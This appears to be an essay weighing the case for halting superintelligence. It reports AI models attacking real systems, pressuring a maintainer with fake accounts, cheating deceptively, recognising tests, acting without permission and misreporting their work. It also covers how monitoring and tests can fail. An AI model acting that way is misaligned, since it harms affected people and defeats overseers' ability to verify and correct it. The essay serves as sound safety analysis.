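In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the usual safeguards against cyberattacks were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of the 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. AISI (2026) describes the worst case, in which the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press its maintainer to accept the code. No real-world harm resulted.

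AISI's researchers then recreated the exercise in simulation to find out why. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The same problems appeared in other companies' models, though less prominently.

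These results are strong evidence that the model does not reliably behave as its makers intend, but weaker evidence of the long-term hostile goals that MIRI fears. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), which discusses this incident and some earlier ones, names two faults: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The conditions were also unusual. Axios reports that nobody had told the model to avoid the internet, and that AISI could not be sure when the model understood that its actions were real. According to The Record, AISI urged people to interpret the incident with "caution and nuance".

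A good result would have been even harder to interpret. Newer Claude models behaved better in this scenario, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why. Training may have improved the models, or they may have detected that they were being tested. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, found that models had begun to distinguish tests from real use more often.

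A little arithmetic shows how much this matters. Let T be the chance, before a test, that a model is trustworthy, and let f be the chance that an untrustworthy model passes anyway. If trustworthy models always pass, then after a pass the chance that the model is trustworthy is

T / (T + (1 − T)f).

Suppose T, the chance that a model is trustworthy, is 50%. If an untrustworthy model fails half the time, one pass raises T to 67%. But if the untrustworthy model recognises 98% of tests and behaves perfectly in those, f, its chance of passing, rises to 99%, and one pass raises T only to 50.3%. A hundred passes would raise T to about 73%, and only if the model's chance of recognising each test did not depend on whether it had recognised the others. That condition would not hold for a model that has learned the general signs of a test.

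Even a model that can't recognise tests might pass them while having bad goals. AISI tested whether several models would sabotage safety research, found no confirmed case, and called the evidence encouraging. But it added that sophisticated models "might only engage in sabotage when confident of success". A superintelligence would be confident of success much more often than the models AISI tested.

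Finding out what models have already done is also hard. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four other cases in which Claude models gained access to real systems during exercises. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet connection, but someone had set up the test environment incorrectly. The company's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed one of the four cases. A second search, of 481 million, found all four and nothing else as severe. No human team could have read that many transcripts, so Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged. The second search is fairly reassuring about this kind of incident, but because it began by looking for signs of internet access, it might miss misconduct that nobody had thought to look for.

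### Reading a network's internals

If a model can fake good behaviour, one remedy is to examine the computation that produces it. Interpretability researchers search a network for patterns of activity that correspond to concepts, such as a place or a lie, and then check which patterns are active while the model works. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's published account of Claude Mythos Preview, a model from earlier in 2026, describes an early version cheating on a task. A tool that translates internal activity into words produced the description "generating a strategic response to cheat while maintaining plausible deniability". This is useful because cheating can look like an honest mistake to someone who sees only the model's behaviour.

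Interpretability has also worked in a blind trial. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the network and its training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only converse with the model, failed. In the same year, Anthropic's researchers suppressed the patterns in Claude Sonnet 4.5 linked to recognising tests, and the model then misbehaved somewhat more often. Examining a model's internals can therefore partly correct for the main weakness of behavioural tests.

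The method is much less able to show that a model has no bad goals. The teams in the blind trial knew there was something to find, because their colleagues had planted it. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers traced how a model arrived at particular answers and got a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. A plan to deceive could be in the part they could not explain. Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, argued that year that the method would not reliably find deceptive AI, though he thought it worth using alongside others. A superintelligence might also think in concepts that people have no words for, so they might not understand even an accurate reading. Amodei's bet on a dependable method could still turn out right, but nobody had produced one by late 2026.

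### A developer that stopped its own release

Developers combine these kinds of evidence when they decide whether to release a model, and at least once this has led a developer to cancel a release. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The model could do more long tasks without help than earlier ones, but *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that it was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had done. It was also worse about pressing ahead without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. The title of Ray (2026), *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, quotes OpenAI's description of the result.

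This is good evidence that alignment tests can detect a decline, and that developers will sometimes stop themselves because of the results, even when they lose revenue by doing so. But OpenAI chose the tests, set the pass mark and judged the result, without the independent review that aviation depends on. The tests also cannot detect dishonesty that the model successfully hides. And OpenAI's explanation concerned how reliable the model was for users, but a model could be reliable enough for them and still be far from meeting a 0.1% limit on the risk of catastrophe.

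A decision about release may also come too late. When Anthropic assessed Mythos Preview, it introduced a 24-hour alignment review before using the model widely inside the company. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that the most worrying behaviour emerged only afterwards, during monitored internal use. The institute concludes that developers should rely more on gradual deployment and live monitoring, and OpenAI described a similar layered approach in November 2026. This approach makes sense for models whose mistakes people can correct, but a superintelligence's first serious mistake might occur inside the company and disable the monitoring.

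### Whether each generation can check the next

Optimists point out that measures of alignment have improved quickly. In Anthropic's test of whether a model takes destructive actions in a working computer system, the failure rate was 25.0% for Claude Opus 4.5, 8.2% for Opus 4.6 and 0.8% for Mythos Preview, according to *Reckless Agentic Behavior*. They also argue that researchers could use a model they trust to check a slightly more capable one, then use that one to check the next, and so on up to a superintelligence. Checking work is often easier than doing it, just as someone who could never solve a hard sudoku can confirm in a minute that a solution is correct.

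The trend is real, but it would have to continue for a long time. If each new generation cut the failure rate by a factor of ten, five more generations would bring it to about one in 12 million, close to the rate that Price took from aviation. Testers would then need about 30 million cases without a failure to confirm a rate of one in 10 million. The test also counts all failures equally, however much damage they would do. *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* points out that a model's average conduct can improve while its remaining failures become more severe, because people give more capable models more power and independence. Not every new model has been an improvement, either. GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor, and XenoSpectrum reports that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model in Anthropic's and AISI's tests.

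A chain of checks can also fail at any link. If each of ten handovers from one generation to the next has a 99% chance of preserving alignment, the whole chain has about a 90% chance. To keep the total risk below 0.1%, each handover's chance of failure would have to be below about 1 in 10,000. Later checks would reduce the risk if they could catch earlier mistakes. But a corrupted checker might hide a fault in its successor, and models trained in similar ways may miss the same faults.

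The main reply to the optimists is that premise 3 concerns systems that people can no longer check. So far, people have been able to inspect the behavior of every model behind these improving numbers, at least afterwards. They can check a sudoku solution because the rules are short and complete, but nobody has such rules for judging whether a superintelligence's plan for an economy would leave humans in control in 30 years. Using the same methods on superintelligence would be an extreme distribution shift. The optimists' evidence is therefore a good reason to expect progress and to keep studying weaker systems during a halt, but it doesn't show that anyone can meet the burden of proof now.

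### What "by deep learning" adds

Premise 3 is about deep learning because most of the difficulty comes from the opacity of grown networks. But avoiding deep learning would not be enough, because a hand-written program with a billion lines might be just as hard to understand, and under premise 2, its programmers would bear the same burden. No other route to superintelligence is close to working, so a halt on building it by deep learning would for now stop nearly all attempts.

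Two proposals would keep deep learning but rely less on trusting the network. In 2024 David Dalrymple and colleagues, including Bengio, Russell and Tegmark, described a family of methods called guaranteed safe AI. Each method has three parts:

1. **A world model**, which describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect the world.
2. **A safety specification**, which states mathematically which effects are acceptable.
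3. **A verifier**, which checks a proof that the system will stay within the specification if the world model is accurate. The proof may establish only that a violation is very unlikely.

A neural network can propose both the plan and the proof. A small, well-understood program then checks the proof and accepts it only if it is valid, so no one has to trust the network. This proposal has become more practical because AI systems can now write very long proofs that a computer checks line by line. Proofs that used to take mathematicians years may soon take little effort.

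But making proofs easier to produce helps only with the third part. A proof covers only what the world model includes. If a computer had checked every line of the engineers' calculations for the Tacoma Narrows Bridge, the deck would still have collapsed, because the calculations left out how wind could twist it. In Ord and colleagues' terms, a checked proof nearly eliminates mistakes in calculation but doesn't remove mistakes in the model or the theory. A world model for superintelligence would also have to include people, whom the system might persuade or deceive.

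The specification is harder still. Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, collects dozens of attempts to define the problem of controlling AI, including the hope that AIs "will not do nasty things". One of the few exact ones comes from the researcher Gordon Worley. Let U_H(x) be how much a human values an option x, and U_A(x) how much the AI values it. The AI is aligned with the human over a set of options if, for every pair x and y in the set,

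U_H(x) ≤ U_H(y) implies U_A(x) ≤ U_A(y).

Under this definition, the AI likes y at least as much as x whenever the human does. A computer could check this for a short list of options. But nobody can write down U_H for humanity, whose members disagree and whose preferences may be inconsistent. The definition also admits an AI that values every option equally, because U_A(x) ≤ U_A(y) is then always true. A verifier would accept a valid proof that such an AI was aligned, even though the AI would not care whether humanity survived.

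Guaranteed safety is more promising where people can state exactly what they want. Engineers can define the safe range of voltages on a power grid and prove that a controller will keep voltages within it if their model of the grid is accurate. People might also build a very capable system that output only machine-checked proofs of theorems they chose. It would have much less opportunity to manipulate anyone, though its developers would still have to show that it could not escape the computers it ran on. They would also give up most of the benefits of superintelligence.

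Bengio's other proposal, which he set out with colleagues in 2025, is a non-agentic "Scientist AI" that would explain the world but have no goals of its own and take no actions. One part of the system would generate theories that could explain the available data. The other would answer questions by weighing those theories, and give probabilities instead of confident answers when they conflict. Besides helping with research, the Scientist AI could serve as a guardrail for AI agents. It would estimate the chance that an agent's proposed action would cause harm, and the agent could proceed only if that chance was below a set limit. Bengio founded a nonprofit, LawZero, in 2025 to develop the idea.

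The Scientist AI would itself use deep learning, so Bengio evidently thinks the main danger lies in agency, not in the method. If he is right, premise 3 is too broad and should cover only agents built by deep learning. But he would still have to show that training had produced a system without goals, and a grown network comes with no blueprint from which to prove it. The absence of goals would also not be enough, because a person could repeatedly ask the system which action would best achieve some aim and carry out the answers, and the two together would amount to an agent. If the Scientist AI were used as a guardrail, people could describe harm to it in ordinary language, without a complete mathematical specification. But its estimates would be least reliable for the strange new plans that a superintelligence might propose.

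### Whether control is impossible

Yampolskiy goes beyond premise 3 and claims that nobody will ever be able to fully control superintelligence. He notes that computer scientists normally find out whether a problem is solvable before they invest in solving it, and that nobody has done this for AI control. He accepts that simple cases are solvable, since anyone can verify a program that plays noughts and crosses. For superintelligence, he thinks the best people can hope for is "Safer AI", which he considers inadequate when the danger is extinction.

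Part of Yampolskiy's argument is a paradox. If an AI must follow every order literally and someone orders it to disobey, it can't obey without disobeying, so no AI can follow every order. This is true but does little to show that superintelligence is dangerous, because a soldier can't follow that order either, and no army has lost control of its troops as a result. Yampolskiy also appeals to results in computer science such as Rice's theorem, which implies that no procedure can determine, for every possible program, whether it will behave in a given way. But developers don't need to judge every possible program. They could restrict themselves to programs designed to be easy to verify, as some engineers already do. The theorem is a better argument against growing a system first and trying to prove that it is safe afterwards.

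Yampolskiy quotes Yudkowsky's objection that anyone who says safe AI is impossible is making a claim about every possible design for a mind, which a single counterexample would refute. Yudkowsky therefore rejects the view that the problem can't be solved, though he is pessimistic about present methods. Bourgon hopes that researchers would solve it eventually, though perhaps only after several generations.

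Yampolskiy's arguments mainly count against a complete guarantee of safety, but premise 2 requires only a tolerably small risk. A halt would never end if he were right and perfect safety were required. Supporters of a halt do not need his impossibility claim, and adopting it would make their position harder to defend, because they would be asking developers for evidence they believed could not exist.

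### Whether partial safety makes the failure worse

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne argue in *AI Safety* that if perfect safety is out of reach, imperfect safety may be worse than none. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. It would be wrong to give it to her, because the chalk will not prevent the fall but will help her climb higher first, and she may then die instead of breaking a few bones.

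Their argument about AI has four premises. A safety failure, which they define as an event that kills at least 10,000 people, is certain to happen. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the expected outcome. Safety measures raise AI's expected power at the first failure. And people should not do what they expect to make things worse. It follows that people should not make AI safer. The three philosophers offer this as a puzzle and challenge readers to say which premise is false.

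The first premise looks the most doubtful, but the argument survives without certainty. Suppose a failure without safety measures would do damage D₁, and a later one would do greater damage D₂. If the measures prevent failure altogether with probability s, and otherwise delay it until the damage would be D₂, they reduce the expected damage only if (1 − s)D₂ < D₁, or

s > 1 − D₁/D₂.

If the later failure would be ten times worse, the measures must have more than a 90% chance of preventing it, and more than a 99.9% chance if it would be a thousand times worse. So steady progress on alignment may not be reassuring. A company that reduces minor failures can sell its models more widely and build stronger ones, whose failures would do far more damage.

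Optimists can answer that safety will improve faster than the danger grows, perhaps with help from AI itself. Cappelen and colleagues give three reasons for doubt. First, every safety measure depends at some point on fallible people or devices. Second, the last steps towards perfection are the hardest, much as the centre of a dartboard is harder to hit than the rest, whereas doing damage takes no precision. Third, even if AI's powers to protect and to harm were evenly matched, they would fluctuate, so harm would sometimes have the advantage, perhaps for long enough to cause a disaster. The third reason also applies to the plan of using each generation of AI to check the next, since one bad generation might be enough to cause a disaster.

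A better answer is that people learn from smaller failures. AISI, for example, improved the security and monitoring of its tests after the July incident. Cappelen and colleagues discuss this answer, but it is hard to reconcile with safety measures, because people would learn sooner if they let early systems fail. Deliberately allowing a failure that kills 10,000 people would be monstrous, and safe experiments can provide many of the same lessons.

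In the ideal case, a halt mostly removes the problem. The argument compares safety research to chalk, which is dangerous because it lets a climber continue. If everyone stops before superintelligence, safety research no longer helps anyone build more powerful systems, so the third premise is false until the halt ends. The argument is then a warning about how the halt ends. If reviewers accept a safety case that is only fairly good, developers will build a system whose failure would be far worse than that of any earlier one. Westover has a similar worry about having auditors approve each new model, because companies could continue dangerously "but now with a stamp of approval".

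## What waiting would cost

In the ideal case, premise 4 is the most open to attack. Full compliance removes the problem of rivals and cheats, but it does not help the roughly 170,000 people who die every day, some of whom superintelligence might have saved. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) weighs those deaths against the risk of catastrophe. Bostrom's earlier work persuaded many people to take extinction from AI seriously, so some of them were shocked that his calculations mostly favour building superintelligence fairly soon.

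### Surgery or Russian roulette

People who fear superintelligence sometimes compare building it to Russian roulette. Bostrom instead compares it to a bypass operation for a patient with advanced heart disease. The patient may die during the operation, but without it a small daily risk of death adds up, and the patient can expect to live only a few more months. Russian roulette is foolish because a healthy player could decline and go on living. Bostrom reverses the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, writing that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies", because he thinks aging puts everyone alive in the patient's position.

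His calculation takes what philosophers call a person-affecting view. It counts only the interests of people who already exist, and he leaves future generations for later work. Average life expectancy at birth is about 73 worldwide and the median age is a little over 30, so he gives the average person 40 more years. He then supposes that superintelligence would stop people ageing, and that everyone would keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. At that rate people would live for another 1/0.0007, or about 1,400, years on average. If x is the probability that superintelligence kills everyone at once, building it raises life expectancy when

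(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, or x < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%.

The arithmetic is right, but the limit is this high only on the assumption that superintelligence would end ageing. If it instead added 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33%, and with five years it would be 11%. In the forum discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom told a critic that it could be highly misleading to call a 97% risk "acceptable" on this basis, because the model measures only the effect on life expectancy.

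### How long to wait

Since nobody has to choose between building superintelligence today and never building it, Bostrom next asks how long people should wait while safety research reduces the risk. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate now, which he sets at 1/40, and m₁ the rate afterwards, 1/1,400. Let p₀ be the risk of catastrophe if developers launched today, and r the rate at which research reduces it. If the risk falls by 10% a year, r is −ln 0.9, or about 0.105. The wait that gives people now alive the most years is

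t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)],

or no wait at all if this is negative. For a risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, t* is about eight months. The reason is that a year's research takes 2 percentage points off the risk, but 2.5% of people die in the meantime. A fifth of those people would have died in the launch anyway, so the year costs the other 2% their chance of a long life. The two sides nearly balance at the start, and each later year of research removes less risk. Very slow progress also favours an early launch, because waiting then achieves little.

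Bostrom then relaxes his assumptions one at a time. He first discounts the future by 3% a year, so a year of life 50 years from now counts for less than a quarter of a year today. Next, he supposes that life after superintelligence would be twice as good. Finally, he lets extra years lose value as they accumulate, since few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying at once. He raises the total value of a life to the power of 0.74, a figure from health economics, so doubling that total makes the life only 1.67 times as valuable. The waiting times below are his, and the limits in the second column follow from his inputs.

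| Assumptions, each added to the last | Highest risk at which launching now beats never launching | Wait if risk is 20% and falls 10% a year | Wait if risk is 50% and falls 10% a year | Wait if risk is 80% and falls 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All years count equally | 97% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 14.3 years |
| 3% discount rate | 44% | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 75.8 years |
| Life afterwards twice as good | 72% | None | 6.7 years | 27.1 years |
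| Extra years lose value | 61% | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 31.7 years |

Discounting alone lowers the limit from 97% to 44%, so the 97% figure depends on valuing a year of life at age 1,200 as much as next year. But even in the last row, someone who starts with a 50% risk and waits the recommended 8.4 years launches with a risk of about 21%, roughly 200 times the 0.1% limit calculated earlier.

The model's death rate during the wait is also too high. At 2.5% a year, about 200 million people would die annually, but the actual figure is about 170,000 a day, or 62 million a year, which is about 0.76% of the world's population. The average person may well have 40 years left, but most of those deaths will come decades from now, when today's young people are old, and the best time to launch depends on the death rate around the launch. Using 0.76% for m₀ in Bostrom's formula lengthens the eight-month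 wait to about 11 years, or about ten allowing for the ageing of today's population. If the starting risk were 5%, waiting would still not be justified. These corrections strengthen the case for a halt of moderate length, but they do not justify waiting until the risk is very low. At the same pace of research, cutting a 20% risk to 0.1% would take 50 years, and about half of the people now alive would die before then.

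### Moving fast and then pausing

Bostrom advises developers to reach AGI quickly and then pause before deploying it fully, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He expects a "safety windfall" once the system exists, because researchers can then test it under controlled conditions and use its abilities in their own work. In his example, the risk falls at a yearly rate of 70% for the first few months and 25% for the following year, then 5% and eventually 2% as the easy problems run out. If AGI were available today with a 20% risk, the best pause would be 1.3 years, which would cut the risk to about 10%. If AGI were five years away, he would speed up its development to reach this period of rapid safety progress sooner.

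He chose these rates to illustrate the idea, and no measurements support them. The model also allows a catastrophe only at launch. But a system capable enough to yield the windfall might escape while researchers were studying it, as OpenAI's agents did when they compromised Hugging Face. The most productive months for safety research would then also be dangerous.

This advice is closer to a halt than it looks. A halt limited to superintelligence has to separate it from AGI, which Bostrom deliberately does not do. Such a halt would let developers build and study systems near the human level, and so gain some of the benefits, before stopping at the next step. Bostrom would end the halt after months or a few years, when the harm of further delay outweighed the benefit, while supporters of the precautionary argument would end it only when someone had shown that the next step was safe.

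### Future generations and other things people care about

The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks that counting only people now alive undermines the whole analysis. In *Full speed ahead!*, he points to Bostrom's earlier calculation that cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred million human lives. Most of that value lies in the enormous number of people who could live in the future. Anyone who accepts such figures should wait for centuries if waiting makes extinction even slightly less likely.

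Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize (not the Barnett of Barnett and Scher), defended Bostrom's approach in the forum discussion. He objects that when potential people count fully, the billions alive today count for almost nothing, which he calls a "ghastly moral stance". He doubts that ordinary people hold it, since they have fewer and fewer children and keep burning cheap fossil fuels. Another commenter replied that if everyone became infertile but otherwise lived out a happy life, nearly any politician would call it a catastrophe, although on Bostrom's assumptions nobody would have lost anything.

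The test case shows that people care about humanity's survival, but not how much they would give up for it. One commenter reran Bostrom's first timing model for people willing to sacrifice a tenth of their life expectancy for future generations. With a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year, the wait grew from eight months to 11 years, and the risk at launch fell from about 19% to about 6%. The wait was now at least four years in every case in the model. This willingness to sacrifice seems closer to most people's attitudes than either extreme, since parents routinely give up a good deal for their children. The calculation also uses the exaggerated death rate, so the real sacrifice would be smaller.

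The researcher Jan Kulveit objected that adding up years of life ignores much of what living people want, such as happy lives for their children, a world that does not end, and a world they can understand. Bostrom answered that love for one's children is a reason to wait, but people who love their ageing parents also have a reason to hurry. He conceded that a wish for the world to continue would need a separate analysis. He also said he had examined one part of a complicated ethics and did not endorse it as the whole. That is a legitimate way to do philosophy, but it means his results cannot by themselves refute premise 4.

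Häggström's other complaint is that Bostrom never mentions consent. A surgeon operates on one patient, who can refuse, but launching superintelligence would affect everyone at once. Häggström would want at least a solid majority of the world's population to agree. The best launch date also differs from person to person. Bostrom observes that the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and less time to wait, so giving priority to the worst-off favours an earlier launch. McKinnon applied the same principle but counted people not yet born among the worst-off, and so reached the opposite conclusion.

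Superintelligence may not be the only cure for ageing. Bostrom accepts that better medicine would make waiting much less harmful. If people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years, a 50-year delay would lead to fewer deaths than a ten-year delay does now. One commenter complained that Bostrom models this possibility without estimating how likely it is. The omission matters for a narrow halt, under which researchers could go on using AI to develop drugs.

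### Jones on growth and extinction

Bostrom mainly counts years of life, while the Stanford economist Charles Jones starts from income. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) considers a society that can use AI to grow faster but runs a constant yearly risk of extinction while it does, and must decide when to stop. Let g be the yearly growth in consumption and δ the yearly risk. After T years, consumption has grown by a factor of e^(gT) and the chance of having survived is e^(−δT). One more year of AI raises consumption by a share g but adds a probability δ of extinction. The society should therefore stop when people value a year of life at g/δ times what they consume in a year. They reach that point as they get richer, because extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more.

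How soon it comes depends on γ, which measures how fast the value of extra consumption falls as people consume more. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same satisfaction. If γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and if γ is 3, a quarter as much. Suppose AI brings growth of 10% a year and a 1% yearly risk of extinction, and people now value a year of life at six times their yearly consumption.

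| γ | Years of AI before stopping | Consumption by then | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% above today's | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% above today's | 2% |

So two people who agree about the danger and the growth can still disagree by a factor of eight or more about how much risk is acceptable. When γ is above 1, satisfaction also has a ceiling. With γ at 2 and the same figures, even unlimited wealth would not justify a single gamble with a risk above one in seven. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports a similar pattern in a model where the risk rises as the economy grows. If γ exceeds 1, a planner accepts very little risk however fast AI makes the economy grow, but accepts much more when γ is 1 or below. Economists' estimates of γ vary, but many are above 1.

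Longer life is the exception, because a person who already has plenty gains little from another car but may gain a great deal from another 50 healthy years. Jones found that society can accept much more risk if AI also lowers death rates. On both his model and Bostrom's, greater wealth is a poor reason to risk extinction, and an end to ageing would be a much better one. The objection to premise 4 based on economic growth is therefore weaker than the one based on longer life.

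Jones's first model is little help in judging whether to pause to make AI safer. Houlden (2024) extended it to include growth without AI and safety progress during a pause. In August 2025 Houlden corrected an error in the code, and in the new results pausing was best in some cases.

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) estimates, from the trade-offs Americans usually make between money and safety, that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person. If the danger lay within the next two decades, spending 5% of national income every year to reduce it could be justified, provided the spending was effective. In most of the scenarios Jones ran, spending at least 1% a year was worthwhile even with no value placed on future generations. This supports expensive precautions on purely selfish grounds, but spending on safety research, unlike a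 halt, would not delay cures.

### What people would learn by waiting

A halt has option value because people can lift it later, but that value is small unless they learn something in the meantime. Humanity as a whole keeps the option to proceed later, but the delay is irreversible for anyone who dies during it.

By the earlier formula, a halt is worthwhile roughly when it lowers the risk by more than the loss from the delay divided by the loss from a catastrophe. If that ratio is a thousandth, researchers have to remove only 2% of a 5% risk. The condition is much harder to meet for someone who counts only people now alive and expects superintelligence to give them 1,400 years. About 7.5% of them would die during a ten-year delay, so the ratio is about 7.5%. Researchers would then have to remove nearly 40% of a 20% risk, and even removing all of a 5% risk would not justify the delay. Much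 of the disagreement between Bostrom and his critics is about the size of this ratio.

Bostrom directly models learning by adding safety tests. A developer who sees the results can launch early if the system keeps passing or wait if it keeps failing, rather than fix a launch date in advance. The tests improved outcomes in all eight of his scenarios, but by less than 4%, partly because he assumed they were infrequent and not very sensitive. He also assumed that a system with an 80% risk of catastrophe fails 80% of its tests. A system that recognised tests would fail fewer of them, making the results even less useful.

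**Studying systems that do not exist.** Critics of a halt doubt that researchers would learn much without stronger systems to study. As Bostrom notes, researchers cannot know exactly which designs will matter before AGI exists. If development had halted in 2015, they would not have today's language models and would have missed most of what they now know about how such models deceive and recognise tests. This is a strong argument against stopping early but a weaker one against halting only superintelligence, because researchers understand current systems so poorly that they have years of work left. They might eventually learn all they can from weaker systems, though, and continuing the halt would then lead to more deaths without adding knowledge.

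**Stored-up computing power.** Even if nobody builds superintelligence, chips and algorithms may keep improving. If the computing power a dollar buys doubled every two and a half years, a developer with the same budget could use 16 times as much after a ten-year halt. The first project after the halt might then skip several generations of AI that researchers would otherwise have studied one by one. Bostrom warns that such a leap could be riskier than steady progress. A narrow halt limits the problem, since companies would keep using new chips for ordinary AI and people would get used to stronger systems along the way. The terms for lifting the halt could also require developers to restart in small steps, and in the ideal case they would obey. But the possibility of a leap is still a good reason to distrust any safety case based on systems much smaller than the one a developer plans to build.

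### A ban that nobody lifts

Barnett argued in 2023 that a pause on AI could become indefinite, and Bostrom suggests how this might happen without anyone intending it. People tend to delay a frightening step, like a swimmer who keeps putting off entering cold water. Those who control the decision may also always be healthy enough to prefer another decade of safety research, because by the end of each decade a new group with the same interests will have replaced the last. This could happen even in the ideal case, since perfect compliance with a halt does not ensure that anyone will end it.

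Some halts end quickly and others last for decades. In 1974 leading biologists called for a halt to certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. They met at Asilomar in California the following year, agreed on safeguards and went back to work. The United States banned civil supersonic flight over land in 1973 because of the noise, and the ban was still in force 50 years later. The biologists wanted to resume their own research and had fairly clear safeguards to adopt, but people deciding whether to allow superintelligence might have neither advantage.

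The danger can go into the same sum as the others. Let π be the chance that people never lift a halt even though they safely could, and f the badness of losing superintelligence for ever, as a fraction of the badness of a catastrophe. Leaving aside the ordinary cost of delay, a halt that cuts the risk from p to q is worthwhile only if

p − q > πf.

If f is one half and π is 10%, the halt has to cut the risk by more than 5 percentage points to be worthwhile. Someone who thinks the risk is only 3% should then oppose the halt. Someone who thinks humanity could flourish without superintelligence will set f close to zero and worry much less. Clear conditions for lifting the halt would reduce π, but the 2025 Statement's condition of "broad scientific consensus" is not very clear.

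### When caution has cost lives

Sunstein points out that precautions carry dangers of their own, and researchers have tried to count the deaths caused by one of them. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in March 2011, Japan gradually shut down all its reactors and burned imported fuel instead, and electricity prices rose by as much as 38% in some regions. In 2019, Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi used the differences in price rises between regions to estimate how much people cut their electricity use, and how many more died in cold weather as a result. They estimated about 1,280 extra deaths between 2011 and 2014 in 21 large cities with 28% of Japan's population, which would mean roughly 4,500 nationwide. By comparison, they put deaths from the evacuation at about 1,200 and cited a projection of 130 from radiation.

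The comparison is less decisive than it sounds. Japan closed the reactors to prevent another accident, and the death toll of the last one doesn't show how bad the next might have been. The national figure also depends on the assumption that people elsewhere responded as people in the large cities did. Guojun He and Takanao Tanaka later attributed most of the fall in electricity use to government energy-saving campaigns, and found extra deaths mainly on very hot days, when people used less air conditioning. The two studies give different mechanisms, but both are evidence that the shutdown killed people.

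Economists have made similar estimates for medicines. In 1973, Sam Peltzman calculated how many new drugs would have reached Americans without the 1962 law requiring proof of effectiveness. He concluded that the law had more than halved the number, and that patients had lost more from missing drugs than they had gained from better ones. Critics answered that the decline had begun before 1962 and also occurred abroad, and that some of the missing drugs would have been useless.

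A 2005 study by Tomas Philipson and colleagues examined a clearer case. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees and hire more reviewers, which shortened its reviews. The researchers estimated that earlier access to drugs had saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. They put the loss at 56,000 years at most, even when they attributed all the harm from drugs later withdrawn as unsafe to faster review. But the FDA sped up mainly by adding staff, without formally lowering its standard of proof, so the study is better evidence against understaffing regulators than against imposing a burden of proof.

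In 2019, Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat studied how strict the standard for approving drugs should be. Regulators conventionally accept a 2.5% chance of approving a drug that does not work. Weighing the harm of wrong approvals against the harm of wrong rejections, they found that the best threshold was between 24% and 28% for pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly, and between 1.2% and 1.5% for prostate cancer, which is usually less deadly. Their result supports Bostrom's view that people with a fatal condition should accept weaker evidence of safety. But a bad cancer drug harms only the patients who take it, and regulators can withdraw it. A bad launch of superintelligence would be irreversible and would also kill children who could otherwise expect to live another 70 years.

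## From the ideal case to actual policy

If the precautionary argument succeeds, everyone ought to stop building superintelligence until someone shows that it is safe. A government that accepts this still has to decide what to do when other governments may carry on. Holden Karnofsky and Joe Carlsmith would both favour restraint if everyone joined in, but they are much less sure about the measures that governments might actually adopt.

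### Karnofsky and Carlsmith

Karnofsky (2023) wrote in *We're Not Ready*, "If it were all up to me, the world would pause now." He was then at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research. His pause would stop general improvements to AI, along with work on better algorithms and on the chips used for large training runs. The pause would end when developers could go somewhat further with negligible risk of catastrophe, and resume before the next dangerous step. He thought it plausible that the pauses and small advances together should take decades.

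Yet he was spending much of his time on responsible scaling policies, under which companies keep developing AI until tests reveal specified dangers. He reasoned that very few people shared his view of the danger, so campaigning for a full pause might produce only a partial one. He disclosed a financial interest in Anthropic through his wife, the company's president, and one commenter wondered how far this had influenced him.

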